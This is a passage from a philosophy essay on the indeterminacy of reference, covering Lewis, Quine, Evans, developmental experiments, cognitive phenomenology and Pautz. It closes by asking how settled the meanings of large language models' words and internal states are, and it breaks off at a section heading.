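Lewis applied naturalness to predicates. Sud, in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, constructs two interpretations that this does not rule out. In the first, "something" works normally except when it combines with one property that no expression in the language picks out. Such a property plausibly exists, since a language without words for knowledge cannot express everything that ours can. Every sentence keeps its truth conditions and every predicate its natural referent, so the naturalness of predicates cannot exclude the odd meaning of "something".

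The second interpretation also changes a predicate that could never be true of anything, such as "not identical to itself", so that it stands for a perfectly natural property that no actual thing has or could have. It changes "something", "not" and "or" so that every complete sentence keeps its truth conditions. The predicate's new referent is at least as natural as its old one, so favoring natural referents for predicates does not even settle what every predicate refers to.

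Sud concludes that anyone who relies on naturalness against Putnam should agree with Theodore Sider that meanings of logical words can also be more or less natural. The ordinary meaning of "something" would then beat the twisted one because it is more natural. This extension doesn't remove the local indeterminacy of "mass" and "bald", because the candidate meanings for these words all keep logical words' ordinary meanings. For the same reason, it doesn't help settle whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits or their parts.

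Shamik Dasgupta raised a different challenge in 2018. A community could have a standard on which grue things belong together and green things do not, and could value theories stated in those terms. Dasgupta asks what makes our standard objectively better than theirs. A similar question arises about reference, since such a community could have its own relation between words and the things it regards as belonging together. But this would not make our word "rabbit" indeterminate. The word could refer only to rabbits even if it remained an open question why reference matters more than the community's alternative relation.

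### What Lewis himself believed

Lewis's readers disagree about whether he relied on naturalness in this way. "Putnam's Paradox" discusses language on Putnam's terms, but Lewis thought that beliefs and desires get their contents first. Linguistic conventions then connect each sentence with a condition that speakers believe holds when they say it, and individual words get their meanings last. Weatherson argues in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* that naturalness matters to Lewis's theory of meaning only through his theory of rationality. On this reading, the better-known view is a useful simplification.

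Schwarz says in *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints* that naturalness is one of many constraints on the contents of thoughts. It favours interpreting people as believing that grass is green rather than grue. Many of the other constraints are causal. For example, if round things before the eyes typically cause a state, that state is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. In *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (2006), Schwarz goes further and argues that Lewis could have dropped naturalness without much damage. Williams gives naturalness a larger role, as part of what makes an interpretation simple. From 1975, Lewis held that the correct account of a language's words is the best theory that fits its sentences.

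On either reading, starting with thought does not by itself exclude rabbit parts. Lewis describes the content of a belief by the possible situations in which it is true. A situation contains a rabbit exactly when it contains undetached rabbit parts, so the belief that a rabbit is present has the same content, in Lewis's sense, as the belief that undetached rabbit parts are present. The difference lies only in what the individual words or concepts are about.

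Schwarz is not much troubled by indeterminacy in the semantic values linguists use. He thinks "Kripke" obviously denotes Kripke in the everyday sense, but doubts that linguists must all assign the name the same semantic value. One project may assign it a person and another a mathematical function, and both may work equally well. This is a reasonable attitude to the tools of linguistics, but it doesn't explain what makes the everyday claim true, because Quine's thesis also applies to the everyday word "denotes".

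### Contact with rabbits

A causal constraint excludes many remote candidates more directly than naturalness does. People's use of "London" depends on encounters with London, or on a chain of speakers that leads back to such encounters, and Sydney has no comparable place in that history. Words for numbers and things nobody has encountered are harder to explain this way. But once some words have referents, speakers can introduce others by description, as Lewis's detective does.

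The constraint leaves "bald" unsettled, because meeting bald people does not single out a number of hairs. Williams points out that the constraint would settle "mass" if proper mass entered into causal relations and relativistic mass did not. But relativistic mass also affects what happens. For example, how sharply a magnet bends the path of a fast electron depends on the electron's relativistic mass. Newton's own weighings gave no reason to prefer either quantity.

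But the constraint does not exclude rabbit parts, because nobody can encounter a rabbit without encountering some of its parts. If anything, the parts are closer to the speaker in the causal chain, since the light reaching her eyes comes from the near side of the animal. A causal theory therefore has to explain why "rabbit" names what is in front of the speaker as a rabbit and not as a rabbit part. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". Williams doubts that permutations threaten causal theories but allows that Quine's original argument arguably does.

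### How "rabbit" combines with other words

Gareth Evans looked for the missing constraint in the way words combine. The brown rabbit with a white foot, which already caused trouble for simple reinterpretations of "white", comes from his *Identity and Predication* (1975). The example also supports a positive argument that "gavagai" applies to whole rabbits. Suppose speakers accept "white gavagai" when an entire rabbit is white and reject it when only a foot is. The area that has to be white then has the same boundary as the rabbit. We would expect this if "gavagai" applies to rabbits, because "white" would then describe the rabbit. If "gavagai" applies to rabbit parts, something else has to explain why the colour of the whole animal matters.

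A follower of Quine can supply a special rule. An adjective followed by a noun could apply to a part when the whole it belongs to fits the adjective, with the noun determining which whole that is. "White rabbit" would apply to the parts of white rabbits, and "white house" to the parts of white houses. The rule correctly keeps "white rabbit" from applying to the foot, because the whole rabbit is brown. But it does so by considering whole rabbits, and the further step from each rabbit to its parts does not help explain which sentences speakers accept. Evans thought that the point of assigning referents to words is to explain how speakers understand new combinations of them. Assigning whole rabbits already explains this, so there is no reason to add the step to their parts.

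Quine could reply that a simpler interpretation is more convenient but no more correct. Williams's comparison with laws of nature suggests an answer. Physicists could add a law about how atoms would behave if they travelled faster than light. If no atom ever does, the longer theory fits everything that happens as well as the shorter one. On Lewis's account, the addition is still not a law, because the laws are whatever the best theory contains, and a good theory has no useless additions. If reference works similarly, simplicity helps to make an interpretation correct. Quine would reject this view of reference, but he would then need to justify limiting the relevant facts to what speakers say and do.

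Evans's constraint does not remove local indeterminacy. Every acceptable cut-off for "bald" combines with "man" and "tall" by the same rules, so none gives a simpler explanation of how people use "tall bald man". Proper mass and relativistic mass also combine with other words in the same way, and each accounts for one of Newton's two principles.

Permutations are harder for Evans to exclude because they leave the rules for combining adjectives and nouns unchanged. Contact with things excludes permuted interpretations, and the way words combine counts against interpreting "rabbit" as referring to rabbit parts. The two constraints together therefore narrow the candidates much further than either does alone, but neither determines a single referent for "mass" or "bald".

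### Children's preference for whole objects

Another possibility is that the human mind favours some referents over others. Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, finds the idea of reference magnets interesting but sees little reason to believe that the world fixes content largely independently of how people think. Schwarz similarly suggests that the best interpretation of a language might depend on what its speakers find natural. Lewis objected that this explains the contents of minds by appeal to the contents of minds. The objection has less force if experiments can identify what people attend to without first assuming what their thoughts are about.

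Quine thought that young children do not at first distinguish individual objects from stuff such as water, and that they learn to do so along with grammar, from plurals and from words such as "another" and "same". Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke tested this idea in three experiments published in 1991. They showed two-year-olds an unfamiliar solid object, such as a T-shaped copper pipe fitting, and named it with an invented word, saying "This is my blicket". They then asked for "the blicket" and offered a choice between an object of the same shape in another material and several pieces of the original material. In other trials, they named an unfamiliar soft substance, such as hair gel, arranged in a shape.

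The children mostly extended names for solid objects to things of the same shape, and names for soft substances to the same substance in other shapes and amounts. They did this regardless of how well they had mastered the relevant grammar, and whether the experimenter used a phrase suited to objects, such as "a blicket", or to stuff, such as "some blicket". In the third experiment, children did not show the same pattern when nobody had named anything, so the pattern reflected how they interpreted the words.

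Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner built on this work in 1997 by comparing American children with Japanese children, whose language does not mark the difference between objects and stuff as English does. By age two, both groups applied the name of a complex object to other things with the same shape. For simple lumps of solid material, the American children favoured shape while the Japanese children showed no clear preference. The language a child learns therefore affects where she draws the line between objects and stuff, but children treat clear cases as objects without help from English grammar.

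Some of this preference appears well before children can speak. In 1983, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-old infants a rod that moved from side to side behind a block, so that only its two ends were visible. When the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the block and showed them either a complete rod or two short rods with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two short rods, which suggests they had expected a single connected object. When the rod behind the block had stayed still, the infants did not look longer at the two short rods.

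These results are strong evidence against Quine's account of how children learn about objects, but they have less bearing on his thesis about reference. In the "blicket" experiment, children chose a plastic T over pieces of copper. This rules out copper as the referent of "blicket", but not undetached parts of T-shaped objects. Only the plastic T has such parts, so a child who thought "blicket" applied to them would have made the same choice.

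Elizabeth Shipley and Barbara Shepperson reported in 1990 that preschoolers who are asked to count forks, some of them broken, tend to count each separate piece, whereas adults count forks. Young children therefore seem to favour separate physical bodies, whether or not these are complete members of a kind. A rabbit's attached ear is not a separate body, so a child with this preference would still pick out the rabbit rather than the ear.

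Quine could say that pointing, counting and looking longer are just more behaviour, which he has already allowed for. He granted that people notice conspicuous whole things, which is why his linguist chooses "rabbit" as her translation. A rival interpreter can describe the infant watching the rod as expecting two visible parts to belong to one body. No experiment of this kind can force the interpreter to say that the infant is thinking of the body rather than its parts.

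The experiments provide stronger evidence against the remote candidates if we assume that a word a child learns by attending to something refers to the kind of thing her attention singles out and follows as a unit. The infants in Kellman and Spelke's study had not yet learned a word for "same" that an interpreter could retranslate, and they grouped the ends of the rod by their shared motion. A rabbit's parts also move together, so the principle favours the whole animal as the referent of "rabbit". It doesn't settle what "bald" or "mass" refers to, because attending to a man's head doesn't single out a number of hairs, and no infant, and no physicist before Einstein, could follow proper mass separately from relativistic mass. The principle is plausible, but accepting it already means rejecting Quine's claim that only patterns of public behaviour bear on what a word refers to.

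## What this does to the claim that thought is determinate

George Graham, Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue that only conscious experience could settle whether people are thinking about rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. Their argument starts from the claim that thoughts have determinate contents, but the contents of "mass" and "bald" seem to be indeterminate.

### From determinate thoughts to conscious experience

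Horgan and Tienson (2002) rejected the view, often held by philosophers, that conscious feelings such as pains and itches are separate from the mind's ability to represent things. They hold that there is something it is like to have a particular thought, beyond any mental images or inner speech that come with it. In an example of theirs that Pautz discusses, someone hears "Visiting relatives can be boring" first as a remark about relatives who visit, and then as one about going to visit them. The sound may be the same both times, but Horgan and Tienson say the whole experience differs. Philosophers call the non-sensory part of such an experience cognitive phenomenology.

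With this addition, the argument has four steps:

1. There generally are determinate facts about what people believe and mean.
2. The physical facts do not fix them.
3. If the physical facts do not fix them, only cognitive phenomenology could.
4. So cognitive phenomenology fixes what people believe and mean.

In their 2007 chapter *Consciousness and intentionality*, Graham, Horgan and Tienson hold that the character of experience is enough to determine this kind of content. On their view, thinking about a rabbit feels different from thinking about a collection of undetached rabbit parts, and this difference determines which thought a person is having.

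The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who accepts both this conclusion and step 2 must accept dualism about consciousness, the view that consciousness is something beyond the physical facts. The argument would also mean that no machine without experience has determinate thoughts. Physicalists will reject step 2 to avoid dualism, and Pautz adds that step 3 overlooks other possibilities. Sensory experience might make thoughts determinate without any cognitive phenomenology, or thinking about something might be a basic relation that nothing else explains. Local indeterminacy raises the separate question of what "determinate" means in step 1.

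### Three readings of "determinate"

On the strictest reading, Step 1 means that every thought has exactly one content. Graham, Horgan and Tienson sometimes seem to mean this, as when they say that without experience there would be no "one, determinate, right answer" about what a mental state represents. Step 1 is then false. No fact settled which of two quantities Newton was thinking about when he thought about mass, and someone who thinks that Herbert is bald has no exact number of hairs in mind. Experience doesn't supply the missing fact. Even someone who studies Herbert's head while thinking that he is bald won't experience a boundary between bald and not bald.

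On a much weaker reading, the claim is that some thoughts have exactly one content. Arithmetic provides the best examples. In *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, Pautz (2021) calls the thought that 68 plus 57 equals 125 perfectly precise, at least if numbers are objects in their own right, not sets. This condition matters because mathematicians can construct the numbers from sets in several ways. The number 2 has one member on one construction and two on another, but all the truths of arithmetic hold on both. If numbers were just these sets, there might be no fact about which set a thought about 2 concerned, just as there is no fact about which square root of −1 "i" stands for.

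Someone could accept that thoughts about arithmetic are determinate and still agree with Quine that nothing settles whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts. The argument from determinacy would then show that some content consists in conscious experience, but not that all content depends at least partly on experience, which is what most supporters of the phenomenal intentionality theory believe.

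Step 1 can also mean that a thought never has remote candidates for its content, although it may have several close ones. "Mass" and "bald" both meet this standard. This reading is also strong enough for the argument, which needs only that thoughts are more determinate than the physical facts could make them. Suppose the physical facts leave open whether Elmer is thinking about rabbits or undetached rabbit parts, and he is in fact thinking about rabbits. Something other than the physical facts must then exclude the parts, even if his concept of a rabbit is vague about which embryos count.

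| Meaning of "determinate" | Step 1: thoughts are determinate | Step 2: the physical facts do not make them so | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every thought has exactly one content | False, because of "mass" and "bald" | True, for the same reason | Nothing, since step 1 is false |
| Some thoughts have exactly one content | Plausible for arithmetic | Disputed | Experience fixes the content of those thoughts |
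| No thought has remote candidates | Plausible | Disputed | Experience excludes the remote candidates |

Defenders should therefore choose the last reading, but it makes step 2 harder to establish. If "determinate" meant having exactly one content, step 2 would be easy to support, since nothing about brains or behaviour sets the number of hairs at which someone stops being "bald". On the last reading, the physical facts need only exclude remote candidates. People's contact with London may exclude Sydney, and their attention to whole moving bodies may exclude rabbit parts. An argument that supports step 1 with "rabbit" and step 2 with "bald" uses "determinate" in two senses and is therefore invalid.

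Pautz objects that Graham, Horgan and Tienson neither give a general reason why every physical account of content must fail nor rule out the accounts one by one. The objection is stronger on the last reading, because a physical account can succeed without settling exactly what "mass" or "bald" means.

### What Newton could not notice

Much of the support for step 1 comes from introspection. Pautz reports that Horgan and Graham say content determinacy "is just obvious". As far as anyone can tell, Newton's thoughts about mass seemed as settled to him as his thoughts about apples, yet they had two candidate contents. So a thought can seem determinate without being fully determinate.

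Someone might answer that Newton's thoughts never seemed to him to have exactly one content, and that he just didn't notice a second. That may be true of him, but it may also be true of people who think about rabbits, and failing to notice a second content is weak evidence that there isn't one.

Horgan and Tienson have a better answer. They hold that experience fixes only narrow content, the part of a thought's content that a thinker would share with a duplicate in different surroundings. The surroundings help determine which real things the thought is about. On this view, Newton may have had a settled description in mind, made up of his two principles about mass, and the only problem may have been that no real quantity fits both. In a universe where Newton's physics was correct, someone with the same experiences would have been thinking about a single quantity.

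This answer preserves the claim that Newton's narrow content was determinate. But accepting it means accepting that experience alone does not fix what a thought is about, or whether it is true. It also doesn't help with "bald", because the world contains many exact properties that "bald" could stand for, such as having fewer than 1,000 hairs, and the thinker's concept doesn't determine which one it is.

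Defenders can instead make a weaker claim about introspection. Even if it can't show that a thought has exactly one content, it may show that a thought about a rabbit is not about rabbit parts. Newton could not tell whether he meant proper mass or relativistic mass because he had neither concept. But he did have the concepts of mass and colour, and would not have confused a thought about one with a thought about the other. Anyone who has read Quine also has the concepts of a rabbit and of an undetached rabbit part, and can compare what it is like to think of each. Newton's mistake gives such a reader no reason to distrust introspection when it distinguishes between concepts they already have.

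The reply deals with "mass" but leaves another difficulty. If two thoughts seem different, that is a reason to believe that their contents differ, but not that a particular one is about rabbits. Pautz imagines that Elmer has one non-sensory experience when he says "There's a rabbit" and another when he says "There's an undetached rabbit part". If these experiences are distinct from everything sensory, they could in principle be swapped while everything Elmer sees, says and does stays the same. He would still look at the whole animal and insist that he was thinking about the rabbit, but according to Graham, Horgan and Tienson's theory, he would be thinking about a part.

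Pautz finds this absurd. Some defenders of cognitive phenomenology would say the swap is impossible, because having a certain thought necessarily goes with certain perceptions, abilities and inferences. In his 2021 paper, Pautz accepts this connection but says they can't explain it. If the experience of a thought is separate from these other things, it is unclear why it could not occur without them.

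### Duplicates who would say the same thing

In 2013, Pautz objected more directly to the appeal to introspection. He imagines a population that matches ours in every physical and sensory respect but lacks cognitive phenomenology. Its duplicates of Horgan and Graham also say that their thoughts obviously have determinate contents. On Horgan and Graham's own view, the duplicates are wrong, because they lack the experiences that make content determinate. Introspection would therefore lead to the same confident report whether or not it was true, so Pautz concludes that, by Horgan and Graham's own standards, introspection is "highly fallible" on this question.

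A defender could compare the case with pain. A being without feelings might say "I am in pain", but its false report gives a person with toothache no reason to doubt her own, because hers is based on the pain. Horgan and Graham could likewise say that their report is based on experiences that their duplicates lack. This is a good reply to the charge that introspection is worthless. But hardly anyone doubts that pain exists, whereas philosophers who examine their own thoughts disagree about whether they contain any non-sensory experience. Pautz says that he cannot even imagine what the duplicates' lives would lack. So the objection shows that calling the determinacy of thoughts obvious won't settle the dispute, though it doesn't show that thoughts are indeterminate.

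Some defenders accept that introspection can be wrong. Pitt (2024), in *The Quality of Thought*, argues that thinking is a kind of experience, and he considers what people know about their thoughts from the inside "more secure" than the assumption that natural science can explain the mind. But he also holds that a judgement about an experience is distinct from the experience itself, and that limits of memory, attention or available concepts can make the judgement wrong. Newton, for example, lacked the concepts to see that "mass" was unsettled.

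Pautz's 2021 paper adds a test that anyone can try. A reader goes through a series of mathematical sentences, from "2 is greater than 1" and "2 + 2 = 4" to ones about enormous numbers and advanced functions. She understands them all by ordinary standards, since she can explain each one with some effort. A believer in cognitive phenomenology will say that she grasps the exact content of the first few in experience. This is implausible for the last ones, because reading them would have felt the same if their symbols had meant something slightly different. Pautz asks where in the series this experience of grasping the content stops and finds no answer that stands out, even roughly. That is surprising if introspection reveals when an experience contains an exact content.

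He also suggests why the content seems to be present in the experience. Someone who sees old friends across a room may feel that nobody could have the same experience without knowing who they were, because information about them comes to mind so easily. But a stranger could in principle have the same view and the same sense of familiarity. A familiar sentence may produce the same illusion, because the reader could easily explain what it means.

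### Why some thoughts are less exact than others

Pautz objected in 2021 that a theory of content must explain indeterminacy as well as determinacy. He contrasts the thought that 68 plus 57 equals 125, which seems exact, with the thought that democracy is in trouble, which does not. Suppose a country's elections remain fair while its courts lose their independence. If democracy requires only fair elections, the thought that democracy is in trouble may be false, but if it also requires independent courts, the thought is true. The thinker's concept of democracy may not settle whether independent courts are required.

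Philip Goff suggested to Pautz that some brain states produce experiences with determinate contents, while others produce experiences with indeterminate contents built in. This lets a believer in cognitive phenomenology accept vagueness without giving up the theory. Pautz rejects the suggestion because it leaves the difference between the two kinds of brain state unexplained. The theory would need one basic law linking a certain pattern of neural activity to an exact thought about addition, another linking a different pattern to an inexact thought about democracy, and many more. He thinks any such pairing would be arbitrary.

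Goff could reply that every explanation has to stop somewhere, but people apply "democracy" by looser standards than "plus", and that is an obvious place to look for a further explanation. "Mass" is an even harder case for his suggestion. If someone with exactly Newton's experiences could have been thinking about a single quantity in a Newtonian universe, then the choice between proper mass and relativistic mass arose partly from what the world contains, and was not already left open within Newton's experience.

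### Content from sensory experience, use and naturalness

Pautz agrees that consciousness helps make content determinate, but he thinks sensory experience is the only kind required. An example in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality* (Bailey and Richards 2013) shows that sensory experience is not enough by itself. A person who believes that dinner will be meatloaf might picture a plate of it, or her grandmother, who was famous for hers. Someone else could have the same mental picture while thinking that soy loaf is a healthy snack.

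Horgan and Tienson appeal to the ways a thinker could check her belief, which they say she in some sense understands while she has the belief. Bailey and Richards reply that the conditions under which the belief is true then fix its content, rather than how it feels to have it. The appeal to checking would also leave the content of "mass" unsettled. Newton could have checked a body's mass by weighing it or by measuring its momentum, and for a fast enough body the two methods would give different results.

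Pautz builds up content in stages, using an imaginary man called Karl who at first has no language. Karl's sensory experiences represent simple things such as colours, shapes and movements. Pautz thinks these contents must be determinate, because it makes no sense for there to be no fact about whether someone is having a reddish or a blackish experience. These experiences give Karl reasons for belief, and the correct interpretation of him is the one that makes him most rational given his experience. So if he sees a rock flying at him and ducks, he believes that the rock is coming and wants to avoid it, rather than wanting to be hit and believing that ducking will bring the rock back.

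This stage also explains why Karl can't have beliefs with certain contents. He can see that there are three shells and not four, so he can believe that there are three. Suppose that some hidden mechanism makes him wave his arms whenever exactly 167 shells lie in front of him. One could say that he believes there are 167 and likes to wave at 167 shells, or that he mistakenly believes there are 168 and likes to wave at 168. He can't see the difference between 167 and 168 shells, so his experience gives him no reason to believe one rather than the other, and neither interpretation is better.

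Language lets Karl have more exact thoughts. Before he had words, there may have been no fact about whether he wanted water itself or any liquid that looks and tastes like it when he drank from a river. Once his community has a word that it applies to whatever has the underlying nature of the stuff in rivers and lakes, he can think about water in particular. Physicists likewise made their thoughts about mass more exact when they introduced "proper mass" and "relativistic mass".

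The content of words like "plus" and "democracy" depends on how people use them and on how natural the possible rules for their use are. Speakers use "plus" in a highly regular way, and addition is the simplest rule that fits. Quus-like rules, which depart from addition only for numbers too large to compute, are less natural. Speakers use "democracy" more loosely, and several equally natural rules fit their use. This account, like Lewis's, can leave the content of "mass" and "bald" unsettled. Determinacy is then a matter of degree, and Pautz needs no special law for each thought.

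Horgan and Graham object that naturalness would be one more brute fact. Pautz answers that everyone already believes addition is more natural than its odd rivals. That is true, but people can agree that addition is more natural without agreeing that its naturalness makes it what "plus" means. His case is stronger for beliefs that don't depend on language. Having seen green emeralds gives someone a better reason to believe that all emeralds are green than that they are all grue, and on Pautz's account the correct interpretation is the one that fits her reasons.

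Rabbits are harder for Pautz, because any reason Elmer has to believe that a rabbit is present is an equally good reason to believe that undetached rabbit parts are, and naturalness hardly distinguishes the two. Pautz relies instead on Elmer's sensory experience of focusing on the whole animal. In *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, White says that earlier claims about how experience settles content were "largely programmatic", and tries to make them specific. He argues that attention and Gestalt principles, the rules by which perception groups things, shape what an experience is like and so help determine what it represents. The infants who expected the two moving ends of a rod to belong to one object were grouping them in this way.

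Attention and grouping are more promising than a special feeling for each thought, because psychologists can study them separately from the thoughts they are meant to explain. For the same reason, they are less useful for proving that content requires consciousness. A physicalist can agree that attention to the whole animal excludes its parts, and add that attention is a process in the brain. A defender of the link between content and consciousness would have to show that only conscious attention could exclude the parts.

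## Which kind to expect in an AI system's concepts

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text. Developers train a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of human writing. They usually train it further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and calculates with these vectors.

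People's contact with rabbits and their tendency to notice whole moving animals help to exclude undetached rabbit parts as the referent of "rabbit". A model trained only on text has neither. Whether "rabbit" has as definite a referent for the model as for a person depends on whether something else can exclude the parts, and theories of content differ on that.

### Having no meaning and having an unsettled one

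On one view the question doesn't arise, because what a language model produces has no meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a speaker's intentions determine what her words mean on a given occasion, and that language models have no such intentions. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on which she has in mind. When a model produces the sentence, they hold, there is no fact about which it means. The same goes for "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall. The sentence is true if the speaker is comparing him with other boys his age and false if she is comparing him with people in general. When a model produces it, there is no fact about which comparison it makes unless the user's question supplies one.

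These look like cases of local indeterminacy, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the sentences mean nothing, like words an ant happens to trace in the sand. The examples alone don't support this conclusion. On Field's treatment of "mass", Newton's balance readings are true even though the word had no single referent. "A bat is smaller than a bus" would likewise be true of either kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore need their more general argument, that marks belong to a particular language only if whoever produces them has attitudes that connect them with that language's conventions.

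Meaninglessness also differs from global indeterminacy. Quine's rival interpretations must all fit the facts about when people accept a sentence, whereas an interpretation of a meaningless sentence has nothing to fit. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a chatbot that answers a question about flying mammals by naming the bat. A reader who took "bat" to mean sports equipment would find the answer obviously false and learn nothing from it, but on their account she would not have misunderstood it, because the answer has no meaning.

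Part of their case is that a model cannot distinguish the two kinds of bat internally, because the letters "bat" always receive the same vector. But only the vector that enters the model is always the same. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that the model then repeatedly replaces each word's vector with a weighted combination of the vectors around it, so "bank" in a passage about rivers gets a different vector from "bank" in a passage about loans. A model can therefore have different internal states for the two uses, though showing that either state is about anything requires a further argument.

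### Words that inherit their reference

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues that names in a model's output refer to the same things as ours even if the model has no beliefs or intentions. He starts from Kripke's account of names. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and later speakers refer to that person because they belong to this chain, however little they know about the person. Koch imagines Martha, who first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. Her only belief about Obama is false, but she still refers to him when she asks who he is.

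Kripke required a person who picks up a name to intend to use it as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this requirement. According to Koch, the intention is required because it ensures continuity between a person's use of the name and earlier uses. Training ensures the same continuity in a language model, since developers build the model to use words as they are used in its training texts. Koch extends the argument to "paradigm terms" such as "water" and "tiger", which apply to whatever is of the same kind as certain samples.

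If Koch is right, remote candidates are no more of a problem for models than for people. Whatever excludes Sydney as the referent of "London" already did so in human speech before anyone trained a model on it. But a model would also inherit what people left unsettled. Koch doesn't discuss vagueness, but nobody who passed on the word "bald" ever set a maximum number of hairs, so there is no number to inherit. "Mass" is more complicated because the training text may include both Newtonian works, where the word partially denotes two quantities, and recent textbooks, where it stands for proper mass. The context will often show which use a model's sentence continues. Without it, the word could be less settled than in any one of the texts.

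Shared names have a similar problem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that millions of people are called Muhammad, while a model starts with one vector for the name. A person who mentions Muhammad normally means a particular man. If a model has no intentions, only the surrounding text can determine which man the name refers to, and if the text fits several, there may be no fact about which one it is. Koch's account therefore predicts that an AI system's concepts will have the vagueness of human concepts, along with some ambiguities that a human speaker would have resolved.

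Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend a similar account of whole sentences, though they end up doubting that it is complete. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because of its causal connection with what the author wrote. Language models also produce new sentences, so copying alone cannot explain why their output is meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald consider a simple program that swaps names and turns "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it is meaningful because the program preserves the structure of the original. They think language models do something comparable on a larger scale, so whether a model's output is intelligible depends on whether its training text was.

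The inheritance account also predicts that human indeterminacy passes to models, just as the meaning of "mass" is as unsettled in a photocopy of Newton's *Principia* as in the original. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object by imagining English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If speakers of English* had written the training text, the model would plausibly have ended up with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the same outputs. The example is good evidence that weights alone do not determine what a model's words refer to. It is weaker evidence that the words refer to nothing. On the inheritance account, a model trained on English* would inherit the meanings of English*, so two models with the same weights could differ in meaning, as two identical photocopies can if their originals do.

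Lederman and Mahowald find a harder problem in names that a model invents. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and state some facts about them. It produced "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it cannot have inherited that referent, because nobody had called him that before. They consider whether the intentions of the model's designers, its users or its readers could supply the referent, and find difficulties with each. If models have intentions of their own, those could supply it instead. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well, and Lederman and Mahowald argue that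 some language models may pass this test.

Invented names are a likely source of local indeterminacy. Suppose a model uses the invented name "Marion Starlight" with a description that fits Robespierre. Saint-Just and Couthon also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and were guillotined with him. If the description fits all three about equally well, Lewis's account implies that the name refers equally to each. A person who had made up the name could say whom she meant. A model can answer the same question, but only those who credit it with intentions, such as interpretationists, will treat its answer as a report of what it meant earlier.

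Interpretationism also makes remote candidates harder to exclude. A text-only chatbot's behaviour consists entirely of sentences, and a permutation of referents preserves the truth value of every sentence. An interpretationist can exclude Sydney as the referent of the chatbot's "London" only by counting facts about the people who wrote the training text as relevant.

### Internal states with a job to do

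Even if a model's words inherit their meaning, there may be nothing inside the model that has content, just as a photocopier prints meaningful words but has no concepts. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that something inside the model does have content. They adopt two conditions from the philosophy of mind. An internal state must carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire, and it must have the function of carrying that information. Functions come from a history of selection. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping it helped past animals survive, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training selects a model's internal states in a comparable way.

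Coelho Mollo and Millière's clearest case is training on people's preferences. Suppose judges rank answers by how truthful they are, and developers adjust the model to make higher-ranked answers more probable. The adjustment favours internal states that track the relevant facts, which thereby acquire the function of tracking them. More controversially, they argue that predicting text can be enough to give states this function in some narrow domains. Their example is Othello-GPT, a model that other researchers trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. It developed internal states that encode each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers changed one of these states from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

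Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively marginal step such as preference training should determine whether a model's words have meaning, when models already write well without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performing well is separate from having content, since many simple animals have internal states with content. This is a good reply, but Grindrod's own view doesn't require internal content. He holds that a model's words are meaningful because they belong to a language that already exists. On both his view and Koch's, we should expect the meanings of a model's words to be about as settled as those of ours.

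Coelho Mollo and Millière call the traditional worries about determinacy "misguided" when the aim is a scientific theory of content. But on their account, selection can favour one candidate content over another only if training included cases where one was present without the other. In the standard example for this kind of theory, a frog that snaps at a speck of dirt has misrepresented the dirt as a fly. But if nearly every small dark moving thing in its ancestors' pond was edible, the frog's history may not settle whether its internal state stands for flies, food or small dark moving things.

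We should therefore expect some local indeterminacy that the model did not inherit from people. A model trained only on which way a balance tipped on Earth would have an internal state that tracked mass and weight equally well, much as the old use of "heavier than" did. Models trained on ordinary text have read about the difference between mass and weight, so they probably avoid this indeterminacy. But they would still have local indeterminacy where two things always went together in the training data and nobody had written about the difference.

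Othello-GPT has an indeterminacy of this kind. Its game records name each square by a letter and number, such as "d3". The rules depend only on which squares lie next to each other and in a line, so they also hold on a mirror image of the board. Column d could be the fourth from the left or from the right, and if the other columns moved to match, every recorded game would still be legal. Nothing in the training favours either arrangement, just as nothing in mathematics distinguishes i from −i. Human players have a convention about where column a goes, but it can settle which arrangement is meant only if the origin of the notation is one of the facts that fix content.

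In other cases the candidates differ more. Judges who rank answers by truthfulness can reward only what they believe to be true. As long as they are right, a system earns the same reward whether its state tracks the truth or the judges' opinions. The two kinds of state could still differ on many questions that the judges never considered, as plus and quus differ for large numbers. Indeterminacy from training may thus affect only a few concepts, but the candidates for each may differ much more than the two quantities that fit Newton's "mass".

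Rabbits are difficult for this account because no training example could contain a rabbit without its undetached parts. The way an internal state combines with others might help settle which of the two it represents, for instance if the model uses it in counting. Evans proposed this kind of constraint, and a follower of Quine will give the same reply to it for models as for people.

### If consciousness is necessary, or if Quine is right

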